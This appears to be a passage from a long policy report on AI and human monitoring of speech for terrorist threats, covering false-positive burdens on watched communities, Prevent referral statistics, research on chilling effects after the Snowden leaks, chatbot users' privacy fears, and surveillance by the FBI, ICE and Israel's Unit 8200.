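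Translation has improved greatly since then, but a model can translate a text perfectly and still not know the local politics behind it. For *Beyond the pale*, a specialist in extremist speech read thirty texts that two language models had both classified as extremist, and judged only ten to be so. The others included six texts that were hate speech without extremist ideas, four news reports, one argument against extremism, and four political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world that the specialist couldn't classify without more context. Three of those four discussions came from the ten texts the models had chosen using one academic definition of extremism, so the wording of a policy may affect which foreign writers are flagged. With only thirty texts, though, this could be chance.

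None of the thirty was jihadist. *Beyond the pale* suggests that platforms may already have removed such material, because the lists of banned organisations they follow focus largely on jihadist groups. Following these lists keeps a lot of Islamic State propaganda off the internet. But a filter built around listed organisations will make most of its mistakes among people with ordinary reasons to mention them, such as reporters, historians and relatives of the dead. Hamas, a listed organisation, was also the government in Gaza, so residents could hardly discuss local politics without naming it. BSR gave this as one reason Palestinians were more likely to break Meta's rules.

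Lists can also cause cruder errors. During the 2021 fighting, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, from its search results. BSR traced this to a contractor's employee who had taken terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. A language model would easily tell the mosque from the group, unless its operator's policy required it to flag the name.

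### The same error rate, ten times the risk

Suppose a country has two communities. Group A has 4 million members, and the authorities scan everyone's messages. Group B has 40 million members, and the authorities scan the messages of a tenth of them. The program wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless people it scans in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 4 million | 40 million |
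| Members scanned | 4 million | 4 million |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmless people flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance that a harmless member gets a flag | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A harmless member of A is ten times as likely as a harmless member of B to end up in a police file, even though the program's error rates are identical for both groups. An auditor who tested the program might therefore well call it fair. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would lower the risk for both groups, but it would still be ten times as high for members of A.

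The imbalance also distorts police records. Suppose one person in a million in each group is planning an attack, and the program catches 90% of the plotters it scans. It would find about four in each group, but about 36 others in B would go unscanned. Half the plotters in police files would then come from A, which has one-eleventh of the population and is no more dangerous than B. Anyone who used those files to decide whom to scan next, or to train the next program, would conclude that A needed especially close attention.

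Defenders of such searches argue that a group that poses a greater threat should get more attention, and they have a point. If plotters were ten times as common in A as in B, scanning 4 million members of A would find ten times as many plotters as scanning 4 million members of B, with the same number of false flags. But only 36 of the roughly 4,000 flags in A, less than 1%, would be correct. Harmless members of A would still be ten times as likely as harmless members of B to be flagged in error, because of the actions of a few dozen people they don't know.

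An operator can also watch a group more closely by lowering the score needed for a flag. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid comments when its software rated them at least 80% likely to break the rules. After the Hamas attack on Israel that month, Meta lowered the threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta had good reason to expect more incitement, but the change also hid harmless comments that scored between 25% and 80%.

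### Who gets reported to Prevent

Britain publishes figures on the people reported to its Prevent programme and on what happens next. Under the programme, schools, hospitals, councils and police have a legal duty to help stop people being drawn into terrorism, and they report anyone they think is susceptible. Specialist police officers assess these reports, called referrals, and pass the more serious ones to a local panel called Channel, which can adopt the person as a case and offer voluntary support such as mentoring.

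People, not software, make these reports, but past reports would be an obvious source of training data. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) mentions that the department is testing new ways to spot people at risk of radicalisation online. Any program trained on Prevent's records would learn which people teachers and police officers tend to suspect.

The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) covers England and Wales for the year to March 2025. These are its main categories.

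| Type of concern | Referrals | Adopted by Channel | Share adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ideology identified | 3,009 | 132 | 4% |
| No ideology, but susceptible in other ways | 1,908 | 198 | 10% |
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 | 612 | 34% |
| Islamist | 870 | 226 | 26% |
| Fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks | 469 | 126 | 27% |
| Several ideologies, none dominant | 424 | 104 | 25% |
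| Incel | 66 | 21 | 32% |
| Left-wing | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| All referrals | 8,778 | 1,472 | 17% |

Referrals to Prevent have kept rising. In *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent*, Henrys reports 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025. Of these, 2,103 concerned the extreme right and 860 concerned Islamism.

William Shawcross's official review, *Independent Review of Prevent* (2023), argued that the programme paid too little attention to Islamists, defining Islamist ideology too narrowly and extreme right-wing ideology too broadly. It listed six attacks in Britain since November 2019, all of them Islamist. In *The Response to the Independent Review of Prevent*, the government agreed that Prevent had applied different thresholds to different ideologies, and attributed this partly to a reluctance to challenge people who called its work Islamophobic. An article in the trade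 magazine Counter Terror Business, also titled *Independent Review of Prevent* (2023), objected that Shawcross had left out the October 2022 firebombing in Dover, which had a right-wing motive.

Prevent Watch (2025), which campaigns against the programme, argues nearly the opposite, that Prevent stigmatises Muslims, monitors lawful expression and draws in children who pose no security risk. It welcomed the report of an independent commission on counter-terrorism law, set up by the Bingham Centre, a legal research institute. The commission found that more than 90% of the 58,000 people referred since 2015 had raised no counter-terrorism concerns, according to GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*. This is consistent with the official record, in which panels adopted an average of 9% of referrals until 2024. The 17% in the table is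 higher mainly because a new way of counting includes people who then declined the support.

The usual way to look for bias in figures like these is to compare success rates. If teachers and police officers reported Muslims on weaker grounds than other people, panels should adopt a smaller share of the Islamist referrals, and they do, at 26% compared with 34% for the extreme right. But Shawcross could say the gap shows that panels are reluctant to adopt Islamist cases. His own claim that the right-wing category is too broad is also hard to test this way. If it were too broad, panels should reject many of its referrals as weak, yet it has the highest adoption rate in the table. He could answer that the panels use the same broad definition. The percentages can't settle the argument because the two sides also disagree about whether the panels judge fairly.

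Ethnicity is a more direct way to see who is flagged in error, though the Home Office data doesn't cover religion. The referral figures below are from Henrys and cover the year to September 2025, and the population shares come from the 2021 census of England and Wales.

| Ethnicity | Share of population | Referrals | Adopted by Channel | Share adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 82% | 3,600 (68%) | 835 | 23% |
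| Asian | 9% | 949 (18%) | 159 | 17% |
| Black | 4% | 401 (8%) | 59 | 15% |
| Other | 5% | 365 (7%) | 47 | 13% |

Asian and black people's share of referrals is about twice their share of the population, and panels adopted a smaller proportion of those referrals. Both groups were about two and a half times as likely as white people to have a referral that was not adopted. This is probably Britain's closest equivalent to an official false-alarm rate by ethnicity.

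The figure is rough, partly because nearly half of the records don't include ethnicity. More than half of the people referred are under 18, and young people are more ethnically diverse than the country as a whole, so a comparison with people of the same age would narrow the gap, though probably not close it. A referral that doesn't reach adoption isn't always a mistake. In the year to March 2025, officials directed most of the people they turned away from Channel to other services, such as health and education.

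Steve Gallant, who helped to stop the 2019 London Bridge attacker, argues in UnHerd (2026) that referrals reflect attention as well as threat. The timing supports him. Referrals in the first three months of 2025 were 82% higher than a year earlier, and Axel Rudakubana went on trial that January for murdering three girls at a dance class in Southport. *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) reports that referrals for fascination with extreme violence fell from 286 in April to June to 183 in July to September, and that the Home Office thought the summer holidays might be the reason. Teachers probably referred fewer teenagers because they weren't seeing them, not because teenagers had lost interest in violence.

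The outcome also depends on where a person lives. Panels adopted 23% of referrals in the North West and 14% in the South East. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) warns that panels now discuss more borderline cases, which raises the risk of inconsistent decisions between areas. The auditors want the Home Office to agree a single view of thresholds.

Autistic people are also overrepresented. Of the 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, 797 (9%) involved a confirmed diagnosis of autism, and another 429 involved an unconfirmed one. Local Government Lawyer puts the prevalence among schoolchildren at around 3%. The figures can't show whether autistic people are at risk more often or are misread more often.

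### Would a search for planning be fairer?

One remedy is to look only for preparation and ignore beliefs. Hateful talk doesn't distinguish the people who act from those who don't, so a detector that ignored it would lose little. It would also have no reason to flag a Muslim for discussing religion or a black teenager for swearing. Looking for beliefs can also miss dangerous people. Rudakubana was referred to Prevent three times before the murders, and officials closed his case because he had no clear ideology. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) quotes guidance from February 2026 stating that a referral doesn't require a clear ideology.

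A policy about targets, weapons and timing would help most where the unfairness comes from official lists of organisations, because it needn't name any. A Gazan could then mention Hamas, and a reporter could quote the Islamic State, without being flagged.

It would help less with prejudice in the model itself. The invented market message doesn't state its writer's intent, so a model has to guess it. If the writer's name were Mohammed, a model that linked Muslim names with violence might give the same sixteen words a higher score. Berlin and Swanda found that the hardest cases depend on how suspicious one should be of the user, and prejudice could easily affect that judgment. An operator could easily check for it by running the same messages through the model with different names and dialects and comparing the scores.

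Mistakes of language might even get worse when a program looks for attack planning instead of extremist beliefs. The Palestinian worker's caption contained no ideology, so a program that looked only for extremist beliefs would probably have ignored it. It caused alarm because the translation read like an instruction to attack.

Where the unfairness comes from heavier monitoring, looking for planning would not reduce it. If the program still wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless people, group A would still have 4,000 false flags, and a member of A would still be ten times as likely as a member of B to receive one.

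Some of the burden of false flags would also shift to other people. CREST's study of protesters suggests that communities that organise demonstrations would be flagged more often. This matters in the United States, where agencies have a record of monitoring dissent. Prevent's figures suggest that children might also be flagged more often. Those aged 11 to 15 account for 52% of referrals for fascination with extreme violence, compared with 23% of Islamist referrals. A child who asks detailed questions about past attacks out of fascination could easily look like somebody preparing one.

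No police force, intelligence agency, platform or AI company appears to have published error rates by ethnicity, religion, language or dialect for a system that looks for attack plans. Brown and colleagues' study, the most careful academic attempt, covered only English-speaking right-wing extremists, so it can't provide those rates.

There may be too few real plotters to compare how many a system catches in each group. False-positive rates are much easier to compare, because harmless people are plentiful. Suppose a program wrongly flags 0.1% of one group and 0.2% of another. A tester with about 23,500 harmless people from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a large AI company has many times that number of users. The company would need to know or guess each user's group, which is itself an intrusion on privacy. Testers can avoid this by swapping the names and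 dialects in test messages, which requires no personal data.

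## Does being monitored change what people say, read and ask?

The false flags counted so far affect people who wrote something, but monitoring can also deter people from writing. If the hypothetical novelist has heard about the Vancouver pupil who had to see the principal over a short story, she may delete her question about the railway station before sending it, and no company will have a record of it.

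A chilling effect happens when people avoid lawful speech, reading or questions because they fear being watched. A plotter who stops posting about his target doesn't count, because planning an attack isn't lawful. A reader who loses interest in a subject doesn't count either, because fear isn't what stopped him. Someone who is afraid to use a search engine and asks a librarian instead is harder to classify, because she still got her answer.

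Researchers can't observe speech that monitoring prevented, so they have to estimate what people would otherwise have said. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) reviews decades of doubt about whether this is possible. Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of chilling effects theory, conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, pointed out that if courts accept people's word that surveillance silenced them, anyone can make the claim, but if courts demand proof, hardly anyone can supply it.

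American courts have mostly demanded proof of specific harm. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the army's collection of data on civilians, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for such harm. In 2013 it called the costs people incur because they fear surveillance "self-inflicted".

### Page views and searches after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden that revealed how the National Security Agency collected internet data. Millions of people learned then that the government might be watching, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after the news.

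Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a Department of Homeland Security list for staff who monitored social media. He asked people in an online panel how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so on average people leaned slightly towards not avoiding the topics.

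He then counted each month's views from January 2012 to August 2014. The monthly average fell by 19% after June 2013, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Because traffic might have been falling anyway, he also fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. The table shows that gap for different sets of articles.

| Articles | Immediate change in views, June 2013 |
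| --- | --- |
| 48 on terrorism | −34% |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | −24% |
| 30 on terrorism that the panel rated most sensitive | −26% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

The Hamas article matters because its readership rose during wars in Gaza, reaching 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without it, views of the other terrorism articles also went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by 26,000, which Penney took as a sign of a lasting chilling effect.

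Penney subtracts the 15% dip across Wikipedia from the fall in the terrorism articles and attributes the remaining ten points or so to fear of surveillance. After a standard correction for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next, the fall for the sensitive terrorism articles stays at 25%. The fall in the security articles, which seemed to weaken his explanation, shrinks from 19% to 7% and is no longer statistically significant.

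The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the care taken in Penney's study but noted that it counted only desktop views. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used Penney's findings as evidence of harm. The Justice Department hired a statistician to challenge the findings, and the lack of mobile views became one of several objections in court.

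Salzberg's most damaging criticism, in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), is that views of the 48 articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the leaks. Interest in articles such as "car bomb" may simply have been returning to normal. The April spike pulls up the end of the pre-leak trend line, which makes the gap in June look larger. A Wikimedia witness had also testified that English Wikipedia loses some readers every summer, when schools close.

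Salzberg also found that mobile devices accounted for about 12% of Wikipedia's page views at the start of the study and 32% at the end. If readers of the terrorism articles switched to mobile at the same pace, desktop views would have fallen by about 23% over the period even if nobody was afraid. That decline would be gradual, so it weakens Penney's claim of a lasting decline more than his claim of a sudden drop.

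Salzberg roughly adjusted for mobile readers and found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above the levels of 2012 to 2014. This doesn't quite prove that the chilling effect faded, because major terrorist attacks in the later years brought readers back to these articles.

In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney called this analysis flawed. He tested other months as the turning point and found that June 2013 fitted best. Salzberg answered that the test was unsuitable for monthly data and that no model with a single turning point was adequate, but he did not offer a better one. The two men were working for opposing sides in the lawsuit, which the judge dismissed in 2019. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Judge dismisses Wikimedia case against NSA over Upstream surveillance*, the judge noted that Penney's data ended before the foundation sued.

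A sudden fall of up to a tenth in June 2013 is plausible, since the articles on security agencies show a much smaller one. The evidence for a long-term decline is poor.

Penney adapted his design from a study of Google searches by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker. They had people rate how likely each search term was to cause trouble with the government, then compared how often people searched for the terms before and after the leaks. Penney gives the fall as 5%, while one draft of the Marthews and Tucker paper puts it at roughly 10% for the highest-rated terms. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the change "small but definite" and dismissed a headline about Americans abandoning forbidden words as a wild exaggeration. Salzberg points out that one of the estimates, which adjusts for more variables, is smaller and not statistically significant.

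The basic weakness of both studies is that everybody heard the news at the same time, so there was no comparison group of people who hadn't.

### What experiments add

An experiment can create that comparison by reminding randomly chosen participants that they may be watched. Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University did this with NSA surveillance and asked participants how willing they were to express their views on Facebook. She started from the "spiral of silence" theory, which holds that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes the majority look bigger than it is.

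In Slate (2016), Stoycheff wrote that the reminder of surveillance silenced people who felt their opinions differed from those of most Americans. It also silenced people who thought the surveillance programmes were necessary for national security, so approving of surveillance doesn't seem to protect people from its effects. The experiment measured what people said they would post, and some who said they would stay silent might have posted anyway.

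In a longer, preregistered study, Festic, Buchi and colleagues sent 827 participants 19 prompts over six weeks. Some prompts described how organisations monitor people's data, and these made participants less comfortable sharing opinions and looking for information online. This discomfort may or may not change what people type.

Karpa (2026) comes closer to measuring speech, because answering a question is a kind of speech. In November 2023 he surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Before some sensitive questions, he reminded one group that the government monitors people and assured another that their answers were private. The reminder reduced the share of sensitive questions people answered by about three percentage points. The assurance made no difference, perhaps because people didn't believe it or because they weren't worried to begin with.

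Three points is a small effect for an authoritarian state, where speaking out is riskier than in most democracies. But it came from a single reminder in a survey, and the comparison group presumably knew something about their government's surveillance too. A study like this measures the effect of thinking about surveillance at that moment, not how much people already hold back because they have lived with it for years.

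Surveys about people's own habits are the weakest evidence of cause, because people may misremember or want to sound careful. Strategic Study India (2016), a blog that reposted a press report on Penney's study, reports an American poll in which 87% of people had heard of the surveillance programmes. About a third of those said they had changed their habits, and 13% said they had avoided certain terms. In Penney's later survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, government surveillance and personal legal notices consistently had the greatest chilling effect of the scenarios he described, but the scenarios were hypothetical.

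The randomised experiments give the best evidence that monitoring causes changes, but only small, short-lived ones, mostly in attitudes. The traffic data show what millions of people did, but not why. Both methods point in the same direction, which is a fairly good reason to believe that chilling effects exist but little help in estimating their size. Marthews and Tucker (2017) argue in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that online surveillance is at least much easier to study with data than the older kind, which relied on informers and police infiltration.

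### Who holds back

An average can hide a severe effect on a small group. Suppose 4% of an article's readers belong to a community that the police watch closely, and half of them stop reading it. Total views would fall by 2%, too little for a study like Penney's to detect. Wikipedia's figures didn't even include readers' countries, so they can't show whether Muslims or migrants were more likely than others to stop reading.

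The experiments and surveys give some indication of who is affected. Stoycheff reported in a follow-up analysis that the reminder also affected racial and ethnic minorities. Penney has argued, in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), that the effect falls more heavily on women and young people. In Kazakhstan, people who used foreign news sources accounted for the fall in answers. Karpa's theory, given in a summary of the study titled *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, is that people with outside information know how far their views differ from the official line, and so know what they risk by speaking. If that holds elsewhere, monitoring would tend to silence the people with the most to contribute.

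For Muslim communities, migrants and journalists, most of the evidence is testimony. Interviews can show why someone stopped going to a discussion group or calling a source, but not how many others did the same. In 2013, the writers' association PEN America surveyed more than 520 writers in the United States. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* cites the survey as support for the behavioural studies, but Cato is a critic of surveillance, and the survey also relies on people's own accounts.

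There are strong claims about the effects of the current wave of AI monitoring in the United States, but few measurements. *Stop the Chill* (2026), an advocacy article from Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that scanning the posts of protesters, students and journalists will discourage criticism. It notes that Freedom House, which rates countries' freedoms, lowered its internet score for the United States in 2025, partly because of plans for such scanning. The score reflects a judgement about those plans, not a count of people who stopped speaking out.

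### What people tell chatbots

A chatbot differs from Wikipedia or Facebook because people confide in it. Some users who donated their conversations for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) had written about trauma, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts. If fear of a police report stopped people from writing about these things, some would lose the only place where they discuss them.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring what people withhold after being told that their conversations might reach the police. The closest evidence, from small 2026 studies in which people described their own chatbot use, is mixed.

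The clearest sign that monitoring discourages people from asking questions concerns abortion. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that some women feared that the government could subpoena their conversations or that the chatbot would flag them, and so they often avoided the subject. The researchers saw no evidence that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT proactively monitor users, although OpenAI says it uses automated detection and human review, which comes close to that. Companies must also hand over users' data in response to a subpoena, so neither fear was far-fetched. But OpenAI's stated reason for contacting the police on its own initiative is an imminent and credible risk to other people, which a question about abortion would not normally suggest.

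*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) describes similar fears among users of AI companions. One worried about being reported for expressing "some political dissatisfaction". But eleven participants worried that friends, family or colleagues would see their conversations, compared with seven who worried about how the platform monitored and used their data.

Some people feel safer asking a chatbot than a person. One participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, was still in the closet and asked a chatbot, rather than a friend, about sexual orientation after transitioning. Another, also trying to avoid exposure, was afraid of chatbots "somehow hooked up to the government" to track transgender people. A well-publicised police referral could lead people who now feel safer with chatbots to fear them too.

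Most chatbot users don't seem to take precautions. Almost everyone in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed to understand them, and most did nothing to protect their privacy during such conversations. One participant had talked to a chatbot at length while grieving for their father. But the study included only people who already used chatbots, so it can't show how many others avoid them altogether out of fear.

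An AI company could settle much of this by varying how prominently it tells users about police referral and counting how many mention distress. Suppose 1% of users would normally mention suicidal thoughts, and a prominent notice cut that to 0.9%. The company would need about 148,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But the experiment would raise ethical problems, both because a notice with that effect would stop about 148 people in the experiment from talking about suicide and because the company would be keeping the notice obscure for everyone else.

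### Silence as the purpose

Supporters of monitoring can reply that it is meant to discourage some speech and searches. Israeli agents who phoned young Palestinians to say they were being watched wanted them to think again. If fear of detection stops somebody from looking up how to build a bomb, most people would call that a success.

The Wikipedia figures don't fit this argument well. Sageman's count implies about 22 perpetrators a year in Western jihadist plots. If all 22 had read every one of Penney's 48 articles every day and then stopped, monthly views would have fallen by about 32,000, or 6% of the drop he recorded. Whatever caused the rest of the drop, it involved readers who were not going to attack anybody.

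Supporters have a stronger case when they say that most people do not change their behaviour. Penney himself quotes scholars who expected the public to get used to surveillance, and about two-thirds of the Americans who knew of the NSA programmes had changed nothing. The measured effects are mostly small. But a minority of the public is still a lot of people, and the experiments suggest that people with unpopular opinions, whose speech the law most needs to protect, are more likely to go quiet.

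Deterring people from speaking can also make attackers harder to find, because detection depends on people telling somebody their plans. The police learned of the Florida man's plan to kill his former girlfriend because he described it to ChatGPT. If he had expected a report to the FBI, he might have given up the plan, or he might have kept it to himself and left the police with nothing to act on. No study shows which response is more common.

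## How do governments monitor speech for threats, and what limits them?

The FBI uses software to sort the tips it receives. The US immigration agency has bought a tool that searches social media, and the Israeli military has reportedly trained a language model on Palestinians' intercepted conversations. American law strictly limits when the state may punish people for their words, but it does much less to stop officials from reading them.

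### Tips to the FBI

At a conference covered by The Washington Times (2024), Cynthia Kaiser, then a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, described how the bureau screens tips. A person takes down each tip and decides whether to flag it. A language-processing model then checks the written synopsis for anything the person missed.

This use is less intrusive than most because the software reads only what people have already sent to the FBI. Dismissing a tip can also lead to disaster. In January 2018, a caller warned the FBI that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might attack a school. Staff never passed the warning to the local field office, and less than six weeks later he murdered 17 people at his former high school in Parkland, Florida. A second reader might have caught that mistake, but a model that reads only the synopsis can't recover a detail its writer left out.

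The FBI's software used to only recheck tips that people had dismissed. Now every tip gets a "lead value" that brings the most threatening calls to the examiners' attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. A low value could therefore delay a real warning, which couldn't happen before. The FBI doesn't appear to have published how often the values are wrong.

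FBI director Kash Patel says this system has saved lives. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* reports his claim that it helped stop a school massacre in North Carolina and a school shooting in New York. The New York tip came from companies building AI infrastructure. Patel also said that people alone could never get through all the tips.

The bureau told The Washington Times in September 2024 that it received about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day. About ninety people working eight-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each, so volume alone doesn't rule out human review. Speed is a better argument for using software, since an urgent tip shouldn't wait behind thousands of complaints about fraud. Neither school case shows that an examiner would have missed the tip without the software.

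Few tips to the FBI lead to an assessment. The bureau receives tips at a rate of almost 1.6 million a year, but it opened about 18,000 assessments a year between 2018 and 2024. Even if every assessment had begun with a tip, only about one tip in 87 would have led to one.

### ICE and "all social media activities"

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) looks for threats in what the public posts, even when nobody has complained. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) describes the agency's five-year contract for licences to Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform whose makers say it analyses more than eight billion posts a day. If a program wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of those posts, it would produce 80,000 false flags a day. ICE can reduce that number by searching only for posts that mention its staff or offices, but most of the false flags would then be on people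 who talk about ICE.

Other parts of the effort began in October 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, asked what contractors could offer. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025) describes a plan for contractors to research people's addresses, vehicles and associates, using commercial databases and social media. Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) describes a request for a round-the-clock monitoring programme. A request for information tests the market without committing the agency to anything.

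In December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used ICE's own documents to report on a broader plan. Wilkins (2026) summarises their findings in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*. ICE wants to watch "all social media activities" in real time, on platforms from Facebook to Pinterest, and has sought contractors to write daily reports that include "negative references to ICE". It has assigned the work to two units, one that investigates crime and one that investigates misconduct by ICE's own staff. According to a New Republic summary that Artistlike reposted on Substack, ICE apparently approved the plan in August 2025 in a legally required privacy assessment.

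ICE has the software and seems to have authorized itself to use it. It is not known how many posts ICE has collected, whom the daily reports named, or whether a language model wrote those reports. The plan has prompted a First Amendment lawsuit, according to Krištopaitytė's *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (2026). She also reports that ICE tells users in a document that they can opt out by not posting, which is the response that researchers of chilling effects worry about.

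ICE has a real security reason to look for threats. In September 2025 a gunman fired on its Dallas office and killed two detainees. DHS's *Statement of Objectives* for one contract covers threats against particular employees, their immediate families and ICE facilities, and reserves all decisions for the government. A daily list of negative references to ICE covers far more people than a search for threats against a named officer would, and most of them would presumably be critics.

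### A model trained on intercepted conversations

The Israeli Security Agency's program scored young Palestinians on their risk of attacking. The Israeli military had a separate project. In March 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic spying branch, had been building a large language model from intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. The model was meant to work like ChatGPT and answer officers' questions about the people under surveillance.

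There is good evidence that the project existed, since a former military intelligence technologist had described it at a public conference in 2024 and former officials confirmed it to the reporters. The project needed about 100 billion words of Arabic. Evidence of its use is much thinner. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the military had deployed it, though their sources said smaller models were already sorting intercepted messages. The military wouldn't discuss the tool but said it uses various intelligence methods to stop terrorism.

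There is a sensible technical reason to train on such material. Most Arabic on the internet is formal, but people speak in dialect, including when they plan attacks. A model that knew Palestinian dialect might have prevented the arrest of the construction worker whose post was mistranslated. But the reported training data came from the private conversations of a whole population, nearly all of whom were not planning attacks. Language models can also memorise and repeat parts of their training text, so an officer who asks about one person might receive part of another person's phone call.

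### How the target widens

Searches for threats tend to grow because officials want to find dangerous people before they threaten anybody. Each warning sign they add brings in people who have done less. Townhall quotes a document in which ICE asks a contractor whether people who have made threats show a "proclivity for violence". The signs include posting depictions of weapons and empathising with a group that has violent tendencies. These are reasonable signs to consider when judging somebody who has already threatened an officer, but an agency that searched for them among everyone would find a great many people who sympathise with a cause.

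Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that ICE is already going too far. In EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* (2026), he says the agency appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes.

New categories of extremism can have the same effect. SOFX's *FBI, DHS track anti-tech extremism as AI backlash grows* describes federal warnings about violence by opponents of AI. Some violence has occurred, including an alleged attempted murder with a Molotov cocktail in April 2026. But the article also cites a poll in which 46% of registered US voters held negative views of AI, so hostile opinion is nearly useless as a sign of danger. The FBI replied that it investigates people who commit, or intend to commit, violence or federal crimes.

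The most disputed case is National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Trump signed on 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman murdered the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum addresses domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It describes Kirk's murder, the attempts on Trump's life and attacks on immigration officers as part of an organised campaign. It also lists beliefs that it says commonly accompany the violence, including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender.

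In the memorandum, Trump directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate people who organise or fund political violence, and to intervene before it happens. The attorney general must identify behaviours, "recurrent motivations" and other signs shared by the organisations behind the violence. The priorities for domestic terrorism work include assault and threats, but also trespass and organised doxing (publishing people's private details).

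Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a 2026 analysis by an author at the Brennan Center, argues that the memorandum is broad enough to cover people and groups that merely support views hostile to the administration. It cites planned investigations of non-profit groups and their funders under a law on foreign agents, and the government's designation of alleged antifa groups in Europe and some Palestinian non-profits as terrorists. Any American with even a slight link to one of the designated groups could then become a subject for agencies that collect foreign intelligence, which work under looser rules.

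The administration says the memorandum is aimed at violence and the people who fund it, whatever their opinions. The text partly supports this, since it makes no belief a crime, names offences that were already crimes, and requires agencies to act within existing law. The attorney general's standing guidelines also forbid the FBI to investigate people solely to monitor speech that the First Amendment protects. Political violence is a real problem, and governments should investigate who funds it before attacks happen.

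The risk is that an official will turn the list of motivations into search terms. A search for anti-capitalist posts would mostly return posts by nonviolent people, because talk of ideology doesn't distinguish a movement's violent members from the rest. The same thing can happen under either party. In January 2023, under President Biden, the FBI's office in Richmond, Virginia, circulated a memo suggesting that agents develop sources among traditionalist Catholics because violent extremists might take an interest in them. The FBI withdrew the memo after it leaked.

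### Putting questions to bought data

American agencies have bought much of the data they can search. Data brokers sell records of where phones have been, which sites people visit and which apps they use. Just Security cites reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database that grows by over 100 billion internet records a day.

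Before language models, analysts could combine such records only by matching exact details, such as the same phone number in two databases. A language model can use the meaning and style of ordinary text. Just Security describes studies in which models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles, identified some people in redacted interviews, and inferred political views that the writers never stated.

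An analyst can also start from a trait and ask for everyone who has it. Just Security's examples include asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE and who might organise a rally against abortion.

In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, his testimony to Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) explains how a model could infer that someone is Muslim even if no single record shows it. The model could combine the person's frequent visits to a mosque's website, responses to its posts, and phone location near the mosque during services. Guariglia argues that many protections used to depend on how much work it took to follow one person. He also expects busy officials to approve a model's conclusions without checking them.

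Language models' errors could be serious, since Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. A correct inference may be worse than an error for someone whose religion the state has no legitimate reason to know.

The security case for combining data is stronger than critics usually admit. Records of a recent gun purchase or repeated visits to the Mill Street market could distinguish someone planning an attack from someone arranging a phone-free lunch. If police already have reason to suspect a person, the technology could quickly clear them if they are innocent. But police can also use the same software and data to search everyone before they have reason to suspect anyone.

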